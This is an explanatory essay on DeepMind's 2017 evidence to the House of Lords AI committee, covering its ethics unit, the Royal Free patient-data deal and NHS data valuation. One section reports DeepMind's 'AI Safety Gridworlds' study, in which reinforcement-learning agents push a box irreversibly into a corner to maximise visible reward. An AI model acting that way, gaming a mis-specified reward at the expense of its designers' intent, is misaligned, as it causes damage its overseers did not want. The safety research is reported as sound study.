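# DeepMind's 2017 written evidence to the House of Lords AI committee

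## The Lords inquiry and the document DeepMind filed

In autumn 2017 DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sent written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The document, numbered AIC0234, is one of 223 pieces of written evidence that the committee received during an inquiry into what AI would mean for the British economy and society. It is of interest mainly because DeepMind was then the best-known AI laboratory in the country and had recently run into trouble over National Health Service (NHS) patient records.

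### What a select committee does with evidence

A select committee is a small group of members appointed by one House of Parliament to investigate a subject and report on it. Some are permanent, but the Lords set up the AI committee for a single inquiry on 29 June 2017. Its remit covered the effects of progress in AI on the economy and society, and the ethical questions that progress raised. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the committee, whose thirteen members came from several parties and included a bishop. The committee could not make law, but it could question people, publish their answers and make recommendations. The government replies to these recommendations in writing and is free to reject them. The committee published its findings on 16 April 2018 as the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), or the 2018 report for short.

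Any person or organisation could send written evidence to the inquiry, on terms that the committee set out in the House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017). A submission became the committee's property, and the committee decided whether to accept it and when to publish it. Witnesses could then publish their evidence themselves if they made clear that they had prepared it for the committee, but doing so made them legally responsible for its contents.

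A written submission presents a witness's own case, and the committee does not endorse it by accepting it. The submission binds neither the witness nor the committee. It is also easier for a witness to control than an appearance in person. The committee told witnesses that they need not answer every question, so a company could skip an awkward one without anybody remarking on it. Avoiding a question is harder in oral evidence. When two ministers gave oral evidence, members asked them about the value of public and personal data, got no answer, and recorded this in the 2018 report.

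The committee heard 57 witnesses in person over 22 sessions between October and December 2017. In its footnotes, a number beginning with AIC refers to a written submission, and a Q followed by a number refers to a question in an oral session.

### What the committee asked

The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July 2017 and set a deadline of 6 September, giving witnesses seven weeks to respond. It limited responses to six sides of A4, but later in the same document it only "strongly preferred" six pages and asked for a one-page summary with anything longer. It asked witnesses to give practical examples and to explain how they defined artificial intelligence. Responses also needed numbered paragraphs, a date, the author's name and a note of whether the author was writing for an organisation.

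Four of the eleven questions were closely related to DeepMind's business. In Question 7, the committee asked how to address the "data-based monopolies of some large corporations", and how to manage data so that it contributes to the public good. The wording assumed that such monopolies exist, which the Confederation of British Industry, for one, disputed in its evidence. The question was also awkward for DeepMind because its parent company was Alphabet, which the committee listed first among the dominant companies in its 2018 report.

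Question 8 was about ethics, and the committee suggested privacy, consent, safety, diversity and the effect on democracy as possible topics. In Question 9, the committee asked when a relative lack of transparency in AI systems, so-called "black boxing", is acceptable and when it should not be allowed. It later chose the word "intelligibility" for how far people can understand an AI system, either through access to its workings or through explanations of its decisions. In Question 10, it asked what role the government should take, and whether and how it should regulate AI.

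DeepMind was working towards a kind of AI that the committee had mostly set aside. The committee chose to write about narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. It said there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and it expected the real risks and opportunities to be "far more mundane". DeepMind's stated aim was to "solve intelligence", by which it meant building general-purpose learning systems.

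### DeepMind in 2017

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The committee gave the reported price as £650 million. In its own evidence, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, saw the purchase of DeepMind and three other British start-ups by American technology companies as a sign of success. But it also worried that investors in the UK were encouraging founders to sell before their companies had reached their full potential.

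DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Go had long been difficult for computers because each position allows far too many continuations for a machine to search them all. AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. One network picked out promising moves. Its developers first trained it on games between strong human players, then had the program play against itself. The other estimated which side was winning from a given position, so the program did not have to follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in March 2016, and beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017.

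The same method shows why question 9 mattered for a company like DeepMind. A network of that kind has no list of rules that a person could read to find the reason for a move. The committee said that deep learning in general involves so many stages of processing that even the developers "cannot always be sure" which factors led to a decision. That uncertainty hardly matters in a board game, but it might in a hospital.

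The committee's 2018 report also cites AlphaGo as a small piece of evidence about transfer learning, the use in one setting of what a system has learned in another. It credits DeepMind with applying AlphaGo to chess, which is a little generous. The program that mastered chess in December 2017 was a successor, AlphaZero, which learned each game from scratch. DeepMind carried over the learning method but nothing the program had learned about Go.

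The company was also well known for its work in health. With the Royal Free hospital trust in London, it had built Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury that did not use AI. The data agreement behind the app gave DeepMind access to data on 1.6 million patients, and academics quoted in ITPro's *NHS and DeepMind data deal was "inexcusable", say academics* attacked it. The committee called the deal "controversial". Any member who had followed the news in the previous year would have known about it before meeting anyone from the company.

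### The visit of 13 September

That meeting took place at DeepMind's offices in King's Cross on 13 September 2017, a week after the deadline for written evidence. It was the committee's first visit, and it gave DeepMind the members' attention before they had heard any witness in public. The committee went to Cambridge on 16 November, where members saw Microsoft's research laboratory and two start-ups, and to the BBC on 20 November, followed by a round table at the trade body techUK on 7 December.

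The committee wrote a visit note summarising the day and printed it as Appendix 5 of the 2018 report. The note is at most two pages long. Any remark in it is the committee's record of a conversation, not text that DeepMind drafted.

### The submission and its date

The submission is a separate document, written by DeepMind. The committee cited it in footnotes and linked to the text on Parliament's data website, where it is item 75216. This account is based on the committee's citations, not the full text, so it does not give the submission's signatory, length or order of topics.

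Judging by its reference number, DeepMind's evidence probably came after October 2017, when the committee published the evidence it had accepted so far. The House of Lords' notice on Parliament's website, *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, gives the number received as 207. AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017) dates the release to 11 October and gives the number as 200. DeepMind's reference number, 234, is higher than either. The notice also doesn't mention DeepMind alongside organisations such as Microsoft, IBM and the Alan Turing Institute, but this is only a weak sign because it names only a few.

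The item numbers on Parliament's website narrow the date further. Written submissions and transcripts of oral sessions share one numbering sequence, and the written submissions' item numbers rise with the committee's own reference numbers. DeepMind's submission, item 75216, falls between the transcripts containing question 120 (item 74820) and question 164 (item 75597). The sessions ran from October to December, with more than 200 questions in total. If the item numbers roughly follow the order in which documents arrived, the submission probably reached the committee in November or early December 2017, two months or more after the deadline.

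By the same reckoning, the government's own evidence (AIC0229) and the Competition and Markets Authority's (AIC0245) were also late. But the order of events affects how one reads DeepMind's submission. On this dating, DeepMind wrote after the members had visited its offices and after it had announced DeepMind Ethics & Society, its research unit on the social effects of AI, in October. The visit may have prompted the submission, but that is a guess.

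### Where the committee cites it

The 2018 report cites AIC0234 at least three times, at paragraphs 76, 286 and 289. Paragraph 76 is about open data, the idea that public bodies should make as much of their data as possible free for anyone to use and reuse. The usual example was Transport for London, which had released live train and bus information that outside developers used to build travel apps. The committee said a number of witnesses thought the government could and should encourage the release of more public datasets and develop open data standards further, which might lead others to do the same. The footnote cites Jerry Fishenden, Braintree, Google, DeepMind and the investment firm Balderton Capital for this view.

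The citation shows that DeepMind favoured a more active government policy on open data, which bears on the second half of question 7. The committee paraphrased five submissions in one sentence, so the citation does not show how strongly DeepMind made the point, what conditions it attached, or whether it cared more about standards or new datasets. The position would be natural for an AI developer, since developers need data to train their systems.

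The committee partly agreed with these witnesses. It recommended that public bodies make their data available to AI researchers and developers "wherever possible and appropriate", while considering its potential commercial value and anonymising it where necessary. It added that open data could be too indiscriminate a way to share more sensitive or valuable data.

The committee cites no oral evidence from DeepMind in the first four chapters of its 2018 report, though someone from the company may still have appeared. It did hear from Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired the Independent Review Panel, an outside group that DeepMind had set up to scrutinise its health work. The committee cites his answers on public trust in AI and on the state of NHS records, many of which were still on paper. His answers are not DeepMind's evidence, since the panel's purpose was to examine the company from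 outside.

Google is even easier to confuse with DeepMind. The two companies had the same parent, and they appear side by side in the footnote on open data. But Google sent its own submission, AIC0225, and the committee drew on it several times, for instance on Google's "Glassbox" framework for interpretable machine learning and on the value of government support for long-term research. A view that the committee credits to Google alone is not evidence of what DeepMind wrote. The same caution applies to the committee's generalisations. It remarked that some witnesses, "mostly larger technology companies", seemed broadly content with existing arrangements for data, but the footnote to that sentence lists four witnesses, including IBM but not DeepMind.

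DeepMind's blog posts, press statements and published research are a separate source. They are often more detailed than anything in the committee's footnotes, and they are good evidence of what the company was telling the public in 2017. They cannot fill gaps in AIC0234, because a company may tell Parliament more or less than it tells the public.

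## What DeepMind said about ethics and safety research

The three known citations of AIC0234 in the 2018 report concern open data and NHS records, so they do not show what DeepMind told the committee in writing about ethics or safety research. The committee's note of its September visit and the statements and research DeepMind published that autumn show the company's thinking at the time more clearly. DeepMind may well have made the same case in its submission.

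### The developer's responsibility

During the visit, DeepMind's staff and the members discussed how AI might help with access to clean water, food waste, energy use and climate change, according to the visit note in the House of Lords report. DeepMind's AI had already cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%.

The committee also recorded a more worrying point from the same meeting, that AI was in its infancy and no one could fully understand what future systems might be able to do. If that is right, waiting for harm before thinking about ethics is risky. A developer usually learns what a system can do before regulators or the public do, early enough to change the training data or drop a planned use.

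Three weeks later, two DeepMind staff, Legassick and Harding (2017), made this argument publicly in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. They wrote that technology "is not value neutral" and that technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social effects of their work. They thought that innovation did not guarantee social progress, and that people had to fight for good outcomes and build in protections from the start. They also wrote that everything DeepMind did was based on the premise that all uses of AI should be socially beneficial and remain under "meaningful human control".

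That phrase is vague. A doctor who must approve every recommendation from an AI system is formally in control, but a busy one might approve nearly all of them without much thought. Legassick and Harding acknowledged that working out what the premise meant in practice would take research. They did not say who would decide whether a particular DeepMind product met it, so by default DeepMind would decide.

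### DeepMind Ethics & Society

At the September meeting, the committee heard that DeepMind would set up an internal ethics unit within a year, but the company announced DeepMind Ethics & Society 20 days later, on 3 October. Legassick and Harding said the unit would aim to help the people who build AI act on ethical principles, and to help everyone else foresee how AI might change society and have a say in that change.

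The questions it set itself included privacy, the economic impact of automation, the management of AI risks, and AI morality and values, according to IBTimes UK. Legassick and Harding gave a more concrete idea of the work by praising existing research, including Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms. Angwin, an American journalist, had led an investigation of COMPAS, a program that some US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. A witness told the committee about findings that COMPAS commonly overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones.

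The unit adopted five principles, under which its work was to be socially beneficial, rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. Most of these are hard to violate, but the one on transparency came with specific promises, some of which an outsider could check. DeepMind said it would disclose whom it worked with and what it funded, attach no restrictions to its research grants, and never try to influence the results of studies it commissioned.

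DeepMind also appointed six outside fellows to advise the unit: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the former United Nations climate chief Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey. Bostrom's best-known book is about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, a prospect that the committee thought had attracted too much attention.

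According to The Verge Today's *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the staff building DeepMind's products but would not help make them. This separation would make it easier for the researchers to criticise a product, since they would not depend on its success, but product teams could also carry on without reading their work. The launch statement did not give the unit power to delay or stop a project.

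DeepMind later described a closer relationship, at least with its scientists. On an undated company page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, it said that its ethicists and policy researchers worked closely with the AI research team to understand how technical advances would affect society. It also said it had supported the Royal Society and the RSA, a London charity that works on social policy, in running public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears from experts over several sessions and then gives its view. DeepMind also gave unrestricted grants to several universities.

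The company's ethicists also published their own research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel considered whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree about morality. He argued that it was better to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair than to look for the one true moral theory and program it in. The paper is a serious contribution to the question DeepMind had raised in 2017, although it doesn't give engineers a way to decide whether to release a given product.

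It is not clear when DeepMind Ethics & Society stopped operating under that name, but the company has since moved to internal councils. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, another undated company page, describes one council that advises research and product teams and another, the AGI Safety Council, that deals with extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council. The councils seem closer to product decisions than the 2017 unit was, but their members are insiders, and the unit's outside fellows have no obvious successors.

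### The ethics board of 2014

DeepMind Ethics & Society followed an earlier attempt at ethical oversight. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the laboratory's technology. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* recounts that the two companies declined to name the board's members. They also did not publish its decisions, so outsiders could not tell what it had discussed or whether it had ever objected to anything.

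The board was supposed to oversee what Google did with DeepMind's work, whereas the new unit studied the effects of AI on society in general and published its findings. So the unit's launch in October 2017 did not answer the questions about the board. The Verge Today complained at the time that the internal board "remains shrouded in mystery" even as DeepMind presented itself as open about ethics.

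The Royal Free affair was the other reason for doubt. Earlier that year the Information Commissioner had found fault with the transfer of patient records to DeepMind, which gave the company an obvious motive to announce an ethics unit. DeepMind admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and of the rules on patient data, and it hired new independent reviewers for future deals. It had already created the Independent Review Panel for its health work. Legassick and Harding invited feedback on the ethics unit's principles and said they hoped to challenge assumptions, "including our own".

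DeepMind deserves some credit for the admission, since companies rarely concede that much. But it concerned one hospital deal, and DeepMind could have answered the complaint about the board simply by publishing a list of names.

### The Partnership on AI

DeepMind also told the committee about its part in creating the Partnership on AI, which it had announced with Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in September 2016. The committee described the partnership as an industry forum for improving understanding of AI and establishing best practice, although charities and universities joined too. One of them was Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the committee visited in November.

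The idea behind the Partnership was reasonable, because a laboratory that takes extra care on its own may fall behind one that doesn't, which gives competitors a reason to agree on standards. But membership was voluntary, and the Partnership was not a regulator.

Smith and Booth (2017), of the medical privacy group medConfidential, challenged DeepMind on this point within weeks of the ethics unit's launch. They wrote to the Partnership that there must be consequences for "innovators" who mislead the public, regulators or lawmakers. They accepted that companies would make mistakes, but wanted them to learn from these openly. In a postscript they repeated a charge from their own evidence to the Lords, that DeepMind was refusing to say whether it had fed patient data to its AI. The question was fair, because DeepMind had promised transparency. But a refusal to answer would not show that DeepMind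 had done it, and the committee later stated that Streams did not use AI.

### What safety research involved

Ethics and safety were separate fields at DeepMind. The ethicists asked what people should use AI for and who would be affected, while the safety researchers worked on the more technical problem of making a system reliably do what its designers intend. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a good example of this safety research, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in late November 2017, around when the submission probably reached Parliament. None of the committee's known citations connects the paper to the submission, but the paper shows what a DeepMind researcher would have meant by "safety" that autumn.

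The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In September, DeepMind's staff had shown the committee's members an example, in which a program called a Deep Q-Network, or DQN, learned the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of games until it could win faster than a human player. The reward in Breakout is the score on the screen, which is also what the designers want the agent to increase. Leike and colleagues were interested in cases where the reward doesn't match what the designers want.

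"AI Safety Gridworlds" presents eight small environments, each a grid of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal square. The agent can push the box but cannot pull it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent steps around the box and pushes it sideways to a place from which it can still be moved back.

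The agent loses one point for each move and gains 50 for reaching the goal. This visible reward does not depend on the box. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which was the visible reward minus a penalty if the box ended up somewhere hard to recover it from. The penalty for a corner was ten points. The hidden score represents what the designers wanted, which was for the agent to reach the goal without doing permanent damage. The longer route takes only a couple of extra moves, so it is slightly worse by the visible reward but clearly better by the hidden score.

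Leike and colleagues tested two agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow, a descendant of the program the committee saw playing Breakout, estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. A2C adjusts its behaviour directly and uses a running estimate of expected reward to judge whether it is improving. Both learned to take the short route and push the box into the corner, which did very well on the visible reward but lowered their hidden score.

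The agents were not malfunctioning, since no agent can be expected to respect a rule that nobody has told it. But the designers of a real system cannot list in advance every kind of damage they want it to avoid. The researchers were looking for learning methods that would make an agent cautious about irreversible changes in general, without a separate penalty for each one. Someone could easily write a program that passes this test by keeping boxes out of corners, but it would be useless anywhere else.

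The box world poses what the paper calls a specification problem, where the reward leaves out something the designers care about. Four of the eight worlds were of this kind. The other four posed robustness problems, where the reward was correct but the agent faced some other difficulty, such as conditions that changed after training. DeepMind later described its safety research under these two headings and a third, assurance, which covers ways to monitor and control a running system. Legg co-wrote the paper, and his AGI Safety Council now considers the same kind of failure in much more powerful systems.

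### Whether an AI system must explain itself

The agents in the box world are simple enough that anyone can watch them go wrong, but it is much harder to see what a large neural network is doing and why. According to the visit note, DeepMind and the members discussed "blackboxing" as "an important engineering challenge to address". Describing it this way acknowledges the problem but treats it as one for researchers to solve over time. The committee had to consider what companies should be allowed to do until then.

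DeepMind used the term "technical transparency" for access to a system's workings, such as its source code. This access often explains less than people expect, because a system's behaviour also depends on the data it receives. The other route to intelligibility was "explainability", where the system itself gives the reasons for a decision. The right explanation depends on who is asking. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it chose a particular route, while a crash investigator needs far more detail.

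The committee accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and unhelpful for many users. It still wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in certain safety-critical settings, even if this made the systems somewhat less powerful and accurate. It was stricter about explanations, saying it was "not acceptable" to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee recognised that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks until researchers found a solution.

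Several witnesses thought the drawbacks of such a demand were too great. Some said human decisions can be just as hard to explain, and that it was unrealistic to hold machines to a higher standard. Others said restricting developers to techniques they fully understood would limit what AI could achieve. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is usually easier to follow than a deep network, but given the right data the network can be more accurate. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia told the committee that people already relied every day on systems too complex to grasp as a whole. He thought the solution was to break them into parts and test each one.

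A group from the University of Edinburgh took this further in its written evidence. It called the decisions of deep learning systems "completely unintelligible" and suggested that regulators license critical systems on the basis of standardised tests, regardless of how the systems work internally. Suppose that one system for reading scans finds 95 out of 100 cancers but its decisions can't be explained, while another finds 90 and its decisions can be. The committee's rule would require a hospital to use the second, leaving five more patients undiagnosed, whereas the Edinburgh proposal would allow it to use the first, provided the tests were good.

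But testing only helps if the tests measure the right thing. In the box world, an examiner who looked only at the visible reward would have passed both agents. Similarly, an AI that reads scans might do well in testing because it has picked up on a quirk of one hospital's equipment, then fail at the next hospital. An explanation might expose the mistake before patients are harmed. It also gives a patient something specific to challenge, which an accuracy figure does not.

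Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, suggested a compromise. He distinguished between explaining a decision process before anyone uses the system and working it out afterwards by testing the system in the same circumstances. He thought society could sometimes do without the advance explanation if the benefits were large and the people who lost out could be compensated. He wanted transparency to be compulsory where fundamental rights were at risk. Reed's approach seems more workable than the committee's rule, which would require a "full" explanation but gives no way to recognise one. It would still leave some hard cases in medicine, because money is poor compensation for a missed diagnosis.

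DeepMind's written position on this dispute is unknown. In its discussion of intelligibility, the committee cited Google, IBM and Microsoft on their commitment to interpretable systems, but not DeepMind. The company's later research gives some indication of how it approached the problem. Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist who met the committee in September, was a lead author on a 2018 *Nature Medicine* paper about DeepMind's work with Moorfields Eye Hospital. Ledsam and colleagues split the work between two neural networks. One turned a scan of the eye into a map of its different tissues, and the other used the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

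A doctor can compare the map with the original scan to see whether the first network has misread it. This is an improvement over a single network that goes straight from scan to recommendation. But the explanation is only partial, because it doesn't show why the second network's recommendation follows from the map. It is hard to say whether the committee would have found this explanation "full and satisfactory".

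The law at the time required less than the committee did. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gave people some protection against significant decisions made entirely by machines. Many witnesses read it as including a right to an explanation. But Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, because organisations mostly use AI to support human decisions. DeepMind expected AI to assist people's work in this way, and the Moorfields system was designed to do so. Such a system could fall outside the legal protection because a doctor makes the final decision, yet still affect a patient's life enough to come under the committee's rule.

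## Who should gain from NHS patient data

DeepMind's eye-scan system depended on images that Moorfields had collected from its patients. Both known quotations from DeepMind's submission concern this sort of exchange, in which the NHS supplies data and a company supplies engineers.

According to the House of Lords report, DeepMind agreed that the NHS "should be recompensed" when it gives companies data to develop AI, but said "there are many ways to recognise and return value". The committee quoted this alongside the argument that the NHS could accept free or cheap access to the resulting products as payment. The quoted words include no price or method of setting one. That flexibility helps whichever side better understands what the data is worth, which is usually the company.

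DeepMind also wrote that the NHS could not "set aside resources to explore in full the potential that AI holds", and that this left doctors and other staff ill-equipped to use it. Julian Huppert, who chaired the Independent Review Panel, broadly agreed. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records him telling members on 21 November 2017 that the NHS lacked the technical capacity to make the most of AI. The volume lists no DeepMind employee as a witness, so his testimony was the closest thing to oral evidence about the company's health work.

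The point about resources also suited DeepMind, which was offering to do the exploring. The University of York's Centre for Health Economics likewise started from the NHS's shortage of money, but asked whether the NHS should spend any on AI, since the funds might have to come from front-line care.

### The Royal Free agreement

Dominic King, the clinical lead of DeepMind's health team, told MPs in January 2018 that doctors at the Royal Free had approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Algorithms in decision-making*, 2018). He said the condition was linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in England and that a quarter of the cases were preventable.

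On 30 September 2015 the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. Under it, DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. The records identified patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The trust made a first bulk transfer in October and then sent more data through a live feed.

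Streams compared a blood measurement that shows how well the kidneys are working with the patient's earlier result, following the NHS's standard protocol. If the number had risen by more than a set amount, the app alerted a clinician by phone and showed the patient's relevant history. Huppert told the committee that "comparing one number to another number is not really AI."

The comparison explains why DeepMind wanted past results, but it is a weaker reason for holding five years of records on everyone, since most of them would never come back with a kidney injury.

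In July 2017 DeepMind published its own account, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. In it, Suleyman and King (2017) reported that nurses estimated the Streams app was saving them up to two hours a day. They also wrote that they had designed the app to be ready for AI-powered alerts, so DeepMind saw Streams as a way to bring AI into hospitals later.

### Whether the trust could share the records

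The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it gave patient details to DeepMind (*Royal Free*, 2017). The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information and that the trust should have been far more open with them.

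Much of the legal argument was about "direct care". Hospitals do not ask for consent every time a laboratory computer handles a blood test, and King told MPs that asking would be unsafe. The trust relied on the same reasoning for Streams. But in late 2015 and 2016 it was still testing the app, and the ICO was not satisfied that the trust had a legal basis for using patient records in tests. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, took the same view. The distinction between care and testing is sensible, because a person who visited the hospital with a broken wrist in 2012 got no care from a software test in 2015.

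The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. It could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not. It required nothing of DeepMind because, as SecurityWeek explained, the trust was the "data controller", which decides how and why to use personal data. DeepMind was only a "data processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions.

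Suleyman and King wrote that DeepMind had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about answering to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They admitted that the 2015 agreement lacked detail and that DeepMind should have publicised the work from the start. The company and the trust had already replaced the agreement with a fuller one in 2016, and DeepMind had begun publishing its contracts with other hospitals. King later told MPs that DeepMind took its share of the blame.

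medConfidential, the privacy group that wanted consequences for companies that mislead the public, called the affair a "fiasco" in its evidence to the Lords. The outcome gives its argument some force. The trust promised to do better, and neither party paid a fine. Another hospital and company in a hurry would not have found much in that to slow them down.

### A fair price

The trust might have made a bad bargain even if it had followed the law. Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, told the committee that public bodies lacked the competence to negotiate AI agreements with private companies, and that the Royal Free case showed them giving away valuable public data "for free".

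The oral evidence suggests that nobody had worked out what the records were worth. Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, told Huppert he thought the parties had valued them at £1.6 million. Huppert replied that 1.6 million was the number of records. Asked how the parties had arrived at a value, he said he was "not sure there was any formal valuation".

For comparison, the radiologist Hugh Harvey pointed the committee to IBM's $1 billion purchase of Merge Healthcare, an American company with the records of five to six million patients. IBM therefore paid $167 to $200 a patient, and at that rate the Royal Free's records would be worth roughly $270 million to $320 million. The comparison shows how widely honest estimates could differ, but this one is surely too high, because IBM was buying a whole business and the right to use what it owned, whereas DeepMind was processing records for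 a hospital.

The Royal Free got five years' free use of Streams, while DeepMind mostly got feedback from doctors and nurses on how well the app worked. DeepMind had not trained an algorithm on the records, so it had no AI product built from them to sell elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge that the trust gave its data away, though DeepMind also gained experience and a foothold in the NHS, which are harder to price. Huppert said members would have to ask the Royal Free whether it had got good value, and that the clinicians he had heard from were very pleased with the app.

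The Moorfields project is a better test of what DeepMind meant by "many ways" to return value, because it did use patient data to train AI. King told MPs that DeepMind had spent months cleaning and labelling the scans, but claimed no ownership of the resulting dataset and wanted the hospital to share it with other researchers. Moorfields would also get any product free, for a fixed number of years or permanently, and the two sides had discussed sharing revenue. King listed direct payment for data as another possibility but did not recommend it.

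He was more reluctant to share intellectual property, because DeepMind used the same general learning algorithms in many fields. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked whether this meant DeepMind could train its algorithms on NHS data and then profit from them outside the NHS. King denied this and said DeepMind was bringing progress from other fields into health. Jones, still uneasy, said that in his earlier commercial work it would have been very odd for a client to hand over something so valuable in return for such vague benefits.

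Harry Hemingway, a health data researcher at University College London, thought it was too early to argue about profits from products that might not work. Giving the hospital a share of revenue would address that uncertainty quite well, since the hospital would be paid if the product succeeded. But the hospital would get no share of other benefits to the company, such as better engineering methods or a stronger position when bidding for the next contract.

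The NHS can't simply name a very high price for its data. Huppert warned that companies might train their systems abroad, under laxer rules, and sell them back to Britain. But he also said that systems trained on NHS records were more likely to suit NHS patients. That gives the NHS some bargaining power, at least if it negotiates as one buyer and seller instead of hospital by hospital.

### Who checks the company

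DeepMind's main answer to worries about oversight was the Independent Review Panel. Its nine members, including Matthew Taylor, who ran the RSA, had a budget to investigate DeepMind's health work and had signed no confidentiality agreement. Huppert said he was free to use what he had learned to set up a competing business, though he had no plans to.

The panel used its freedom to choose a lawyer to examine the Royal Free contract, and Huppert thought DeepMind learned who the lawyer was only when the bill arrived. The panel also paid a company to test DeepMind's security and published all the findings, which were fairly minor. Huppert said the panel had pressed DeepMind to publish all its NHS contracts, and that DeepMind was more willing to do so than the NHS.

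Few technology companies would have agreed to this, but the panel could only criticise. DeepMind had invited the members and was paying for their work, and nothing in Huppert's evidence suggests that they could stop a project or keep the panel going if the company lost interest. In November 2017 Huppert said they were a year and a half into the job, so they started only in about spring 2016, months after the first patient records had left the Royal Free.

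Nicola Perrin led a project on patient data at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. She told the committee that people were suspicious of Google and DeepMind partly because the companies had not made their business model clear. The panel evidently saw this problem too, since Huppert said the business model would be a focus of its second annual report.

### The committee's answer

The committee concluded that there must be "no repeat" of the Royal Free controversy, because another could put people off AI in the NHS altogether. It called NHS data a possible "unique source of value for the nation" and said the NHS should share the data only in ways that let it recoup that value. This is close to what DeepMind had written, and like DeepMind, the committee did not insist on cash. It was more worried about hospitals striking local deals, which might undervalue the data or protect it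 badly.

As a remedy, the committee wanted NHS England and the National Data Guardian to publish, by the end of 2018, a national framework for sharing NHS data, with help from the ICO and from hospitals with experience of such deals, including the Royal Free. The framework would cover the value of the data, access for small companies and patients' right to opt out. The committee also urged the NHS to digitise its records in consistent formats by 2022.

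The proposal dealt with price better than with the problem that had arisen at the Royal Free. It was about sharing data "in an appropriately anonymised form", but Streams needed records that identified patients, because a doctor who receives an alert has to know which patient is ill.

medConfidential was unimpressed. On the day the report came out, it wrote in medConfidential's *Response to the House of Lords AI Select Committee Report* that the committee had suggested nothing the NHS was not already doing. The government replied to the committee in June 2018, and that September the health department issued a first code of conduct for data-driven health technology, which called for hospitals and companies to share the benefits fairly. Its guidance of July 2019 went further. It made hospital boards responsible for agreeing fair terms and told them not to give any company exclusive rights to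 raw NHS data. Hospitals could still make their own deals.

### What happened to Streams and the patients' claim

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the Independent Review Panel ended. DeepMind had earlier promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. It said hospitals would keep control of their records after the move, but the change removed the outside reviewers just as Google took a more direct role. Google decided to retire Streams in 2021. Free use of an app is worth less to a hospital if the supplier can withdraw it, whereas Moorfields could keep its labelled scans.

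Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind for compensation on behalf of about 1.6 million people, alleging misuse of private information. The claim covered the first transfer in October 2015 and the live feed until 29 September 2017, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a group without each member having to join. The members must all have the "same interest" in the claim, which was difficult to show because their records differed. One patient's records might reveal a serious illness she had kept secret, while another's might show a brief visit he had told everybody about. To treat all the members alike, Prismall's lawyers had to base the case on the little they had in common. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, describes the risk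 that a claim narrowed this way has no real prospect of success.

A High Court judge struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 11 December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another*. According to the law firm BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions*, the judges said such a representative claim was "always going to be very difficult to bring", because each person's circumstances affect whether they could reasonably expect privacy. The ruling was about whether the patients could sue as a group, and it does not establish that the original data transfers were lawful. However, few people would pay for their own lawsuit over a small loss of privacy.

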